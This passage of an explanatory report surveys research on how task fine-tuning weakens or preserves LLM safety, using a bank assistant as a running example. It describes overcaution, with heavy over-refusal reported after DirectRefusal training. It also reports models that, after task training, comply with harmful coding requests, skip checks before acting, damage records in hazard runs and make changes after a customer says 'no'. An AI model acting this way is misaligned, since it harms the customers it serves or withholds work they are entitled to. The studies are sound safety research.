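A standard safety test can miss this kind of damage. In *Multitask Mayhem*, Jan, AlDahoul and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 harmless examples of computer code. Afterwards it answered 90.2 per cent of harmful coding requests, up from 39.2 per cent, but only 4 per cent of requests to write harmful text, up from none. The test used only about 50 requests of each type, but the difference is far too large to be chance. Similarly, a bank that trains its assistant on dialogues full of tool calls could find that it still refuses to discuss another customer in conversation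 but is more likely than before to look up that customer's record.

The refusals added to task training should therefore have the same form as the task data. Eiras, Petrov and colleagues report in *Do as I do (safely)* that safety examples which copy the format and prompting style of the task data restored safety much more effectively than existing methods, with similar task performance. Djuhera and colleagues, however, saw no notable benefit from adding refusals about telecoms to general ones. The two findings are compatible if the form of an example matters more than its subject. For the bank, this means keeping the corrected address conversations, with their policy and tool results, and including some whenever it trains on a new product.

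### Two meanings of safety

The telecoms results are compatible with Plaut's because the two studies measure different behaviour. Djuhera and colleagues call a model safe if it refuses harmful requests. In most ToolEmu tasks, the request is legitimate and the safe agent checks something before it acts. Training a model to give a direct answer to every technical question discourages refusal, but training an agent to complete tasks can reward some of the same behaviour as safety training, such as reading the patient's record first. Plaut suggests that this overlap is why safety persisted.

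The models also differed in how safe they were at the start. The chat models in the telecoms study gave few harmful replies before their task training. Plaut expected to start from safe models too, but all 19 open models tested tended to act at the first opportunity, so they had to learn caution before Plaut could test whether it lasted.

The later training also differed. Plaut's helpfulness pairs came from the same tasks as the safety pairs, whereas the telecoms data was unrelated to the models' earlier safety training. A bank that adds dialogues about savings accounts is in between, since the product is new but the policy and tools are mostly familiar.

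The bank needs its assistant both to refuse some requests, such as one for a stranger's address, and to check before acting on others, such as by asking for a "yes" before blocking a card. On this evidence, later task training is more likely to remove the refusals than the checks, so the bank should test refusals after every round of training, even if the assistant still asks for confirmation as reliably as before.

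### The safety tax on reasoning

Safety training can also damage abilities that have nothing to do with harmful requests. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Safety Tax*, using reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. They applied supervised fine-tuning to s1.1-32B, which had already had reasoning training, using 1,000 harmful questions with refusals. Every refusal in the DirectRefusal data follows the same one-line thought, "I should not answer this question!", while in the SafeChain data the model reasons at length before it replies.

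The accuracy below is averaged over two sets of math problems and one set of graduate-level science questions. The harmful answers are responses to 1,000 other harmful questions.

| Stage | Accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Each round of training undid part of the previous one. Reasoning training made the model much more accurate and much more harmful. DirectRefusal then removed nearly all the harmful answers, but left the model less accurate than before it learned to reason. SafeChain lowered accuracy by just 7 points, but removed only about half of the harmful answers.

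Huang and colleagues call the lost accuracy a safety tax and describe the trade-off as seemingly unavoidable. Their experiment can't show that it is unavoidable, because they trained the model for five passes on harmful questions alone, with no mathematics problems or other ordinary requests. With DirectRefusal, the model also saw the same short thought 1,000 times per pass and may simply have learned to stop thinking early. Chen and colleagues found heavy over-refusal after training on the same data, which also suggests that the training affected far more than responses to harmful questions.

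Results for two other models suggest that the trade-off between safety and accuracy varies by model. On LIMO32B, SafeChain cut accuracy on the science questions from 49.5 to 41.4 per cent, while harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5 to 30.5 per cent. On a DeepSeek model of the same size, accuracy fell by only one point and harmful answers fell from 50.7 to 42.1 per cent. SafeChain's replies came from a larger DeepSeek model, and Huang and colleagues suspect that training does less damage when the examples resemble what the model would have written itself. If so, a bank has another reason to train its assistant on good replies from the assistant's own logs.

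Whether the tax is unavoidable has even found its way into the definitions. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as a loss of general performance that safety training will "inevitably" cause, and adds that the known remedies still leave a slight loss. *SAVeR²* (2026), which proposes a reinforcement learning method meant to avoid the tax, defines it as

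J(θ₀) − J(θ), if this is positive, and otherwise zero,

where J(θ₀) and J(θ) are the model's reasoning performance before and after safety training. This definition is more useful because it leaves the size of the tax to be measured.

Later remedies try to protect the weights or limit how far they move. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one earlier method that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning while the rest learn to be safe. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, instead pull all the weights back towards their starting values. In each step of their method, ESPG, they make 30 slightly altered copies of the model, score the copies' replies, and move the weights in the direction g of the changes that scored well:

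θ_new = θ + αg − αλ(θ − θ_start).

Here α sets the step size and λ sets the strength of the pull. Half of the 30 training prompts are harmless, and their reward depends on how helpful the answer is.

| VibeThinker-3B | Unsafe replies | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 15.4% | 93.0% |
| ESPG without the pull | 13.8% | 91.5% |
| ESPG | 9.9% | 92.5% |
| GRPO | 15.2% | 88.0% |

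ESPG cut unsafe replies by about a third, and the model solved only one fewer of the 200 mathematics problems. Pulling the weights towards their starting values seems to have helped with both. The comparison with GRPO is less informative because GRPO used different training prompts and many fewer replies. Latif and colleagues trained one small model once with each method, used the same judge for training and testing, and didn't measure over-refusal. Their result is an example of safety training with almost no loss of task performance, but it is too early to say how often other models would do as well.

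None of these tests involves a customer. An assistant that reasons less carefully might confuse two cards or misapply the bank's policy, but nobody has shown how a given drop in mathematics scores relates to the number of cards wrongly blocked.

### Completed customer-service tasks, before and after

No published study appears to have measured how many customer-service tasks an agent completes before and after training on flagged conversations. The closest is *TAP* (Dong, Shi and colleagues, 2026), which, like Plaut, studies harm on legitimate requests. Its SafeTask benchmark has 1,295 tool-use tasks in 64 business areas. Each task can contain a hidden hazard, such as a command that affects more records than the user intended. The hazard is present in about one run in eight, and the agent can find it only by checking before it acts.

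Ordinary reinforcement learning can teach an agent to skip the check, because checking costs a little in every run and acting directly usually works. Suppose an agent that acts directly earns 1 in nine runs out of ten and −1 in the tenth, when it causes harm, while an agent that checks first always earns 0.7. Acting directly has the higher average, 0.8, so training favours it. TAP replaces the average with a measure that gives bad outcomes more weight,

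(1/β) log E[e^(βr)],

where r is the reward and β is negative. With β = −2, acting directly scores only about 0.08, while checking still scores 0.7. TAP also rescales the rewards within each group of attempts, because the extra weight on bad outcomes would otherwise fade as the attempts became more alike.

In the next table, harm is the share of hazard runs in which the agent caused damage, and completion is the share of tasks it finished when there was no hazard.

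| Model | Harm: before → GRPO | Harm: before → TAP | Completion: before → GRPO | Completion: before → TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 91.6% → 99.7% | 91.6% → 66.5% | 96.7% → 99.7% | 96.7% → 99.0% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 84.8% → 99.3% | 84.8% → 81.6% | 88.2% → 98.9% | 88.2% → 94.1% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 78.9% → 99.0% | 78.9% → 56.9% | 95.9% → 99.5% | 95.9% → 94.8% |

The GRPO results show that task training can weaken safety even when safety means checking before acting, so a bank that rewards its agent for quick success shouldn't rely on Plaut's finding that caution persists. TAP made two of the three models both safer and better at completing tasks, which no training run did on average in Plaut's experiment. Even the best agent still caused harm in more than half of the runs with a hazard. The harm rates partly reflect the test's wording, because Qwen and Gemma were told in every task to use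 as few tool calls as possible.

Increasing the penalty for harm was much less effective. When Dong and colleagues multiplied all negative rewards by eight under GRPO, harm still occurred in 94 to 96 per cent of the runs with a hazard. GRPO rescales the rewards within each group, which cancels most of the increase.

They also trained Qwen3-8B on the retail tasks of τ-bench, the customer-service test that preceded τ²-Bench. They added a tool that asks the customer to confirm a change, and in some runs the customer changes their mind and says no. TAP reduced changes made after a "no" to nearly zero and completed more tasks than GRPO, which made such changes more common. This is close to the bank's rule about getting a "yes" before blocking a card. But the customer gives the whole request in one message, and the training targets missed confirmations, so the result doesn't show how learning to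 refuse an address request affects other tasks.

In *CAST*, Saeidi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report task completion on τ-bench before and after training, but they aim to improve reliability rather than safety. They label each action in a retail conversation as valid or as one of three errors: invented information, a broken rule or a wrong tool. A critic model trained on these labels then comments on new conversations, and the agent trains on the successful conversations along with the critic's comments. The table shows the share of tasks that the agent completed in a single attempt without the critic's help.

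| Tasks | Qwen3-4B: before → after | Qwen3-8B: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Retail (used in training) | 7.2% → 26.1% | 14.1% → 30.0% |
| Airline | 32.5% → 19.0% | 13.5% → 9.5% |
| Telecoms | 25.0% → 26.4% | 31.9% → 30.6% |
| Telehealth | 22.5% → 33.8% | 32.5% → 37.5% |

Both models improved greatly on retail tasks and got worse on airline tasks. The mix of tasks may be the cause. By Kang and colleagues' count, a far larger share of airline tasks than of retail tasks calls for a refusal, so an agent trained on retail may have learned to make changes that the airline's policy forbids. This remains a guess, because Saeidi and colleagues don't report separate results for tasks that call for a refusal and tasks that don't. Labelling individual errors doesn't seem to be the cause, because the 4B model did even worse on airline tasks (13.5 per cent) after training on successful retail conversations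 without any comments.

According to *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese benchmark modelled on this one, some of the original tasks are impossible to solve or have no single correct outcome. Impossible tasks lower the scores before and after training equally, but tasks with no single correct outcome add some uncertainty, because they can make a small change in score look like an effect of training.

The bank can run the missing comparison on its own assistant by saving the weights after every round of training and testing each version on the same card and address requests. If the correction stops the leak but fewer callers get their cards blocked, the correction needs better examples. If the leak returns after the savings-account training, the corrected address conversations belong in that training data too.
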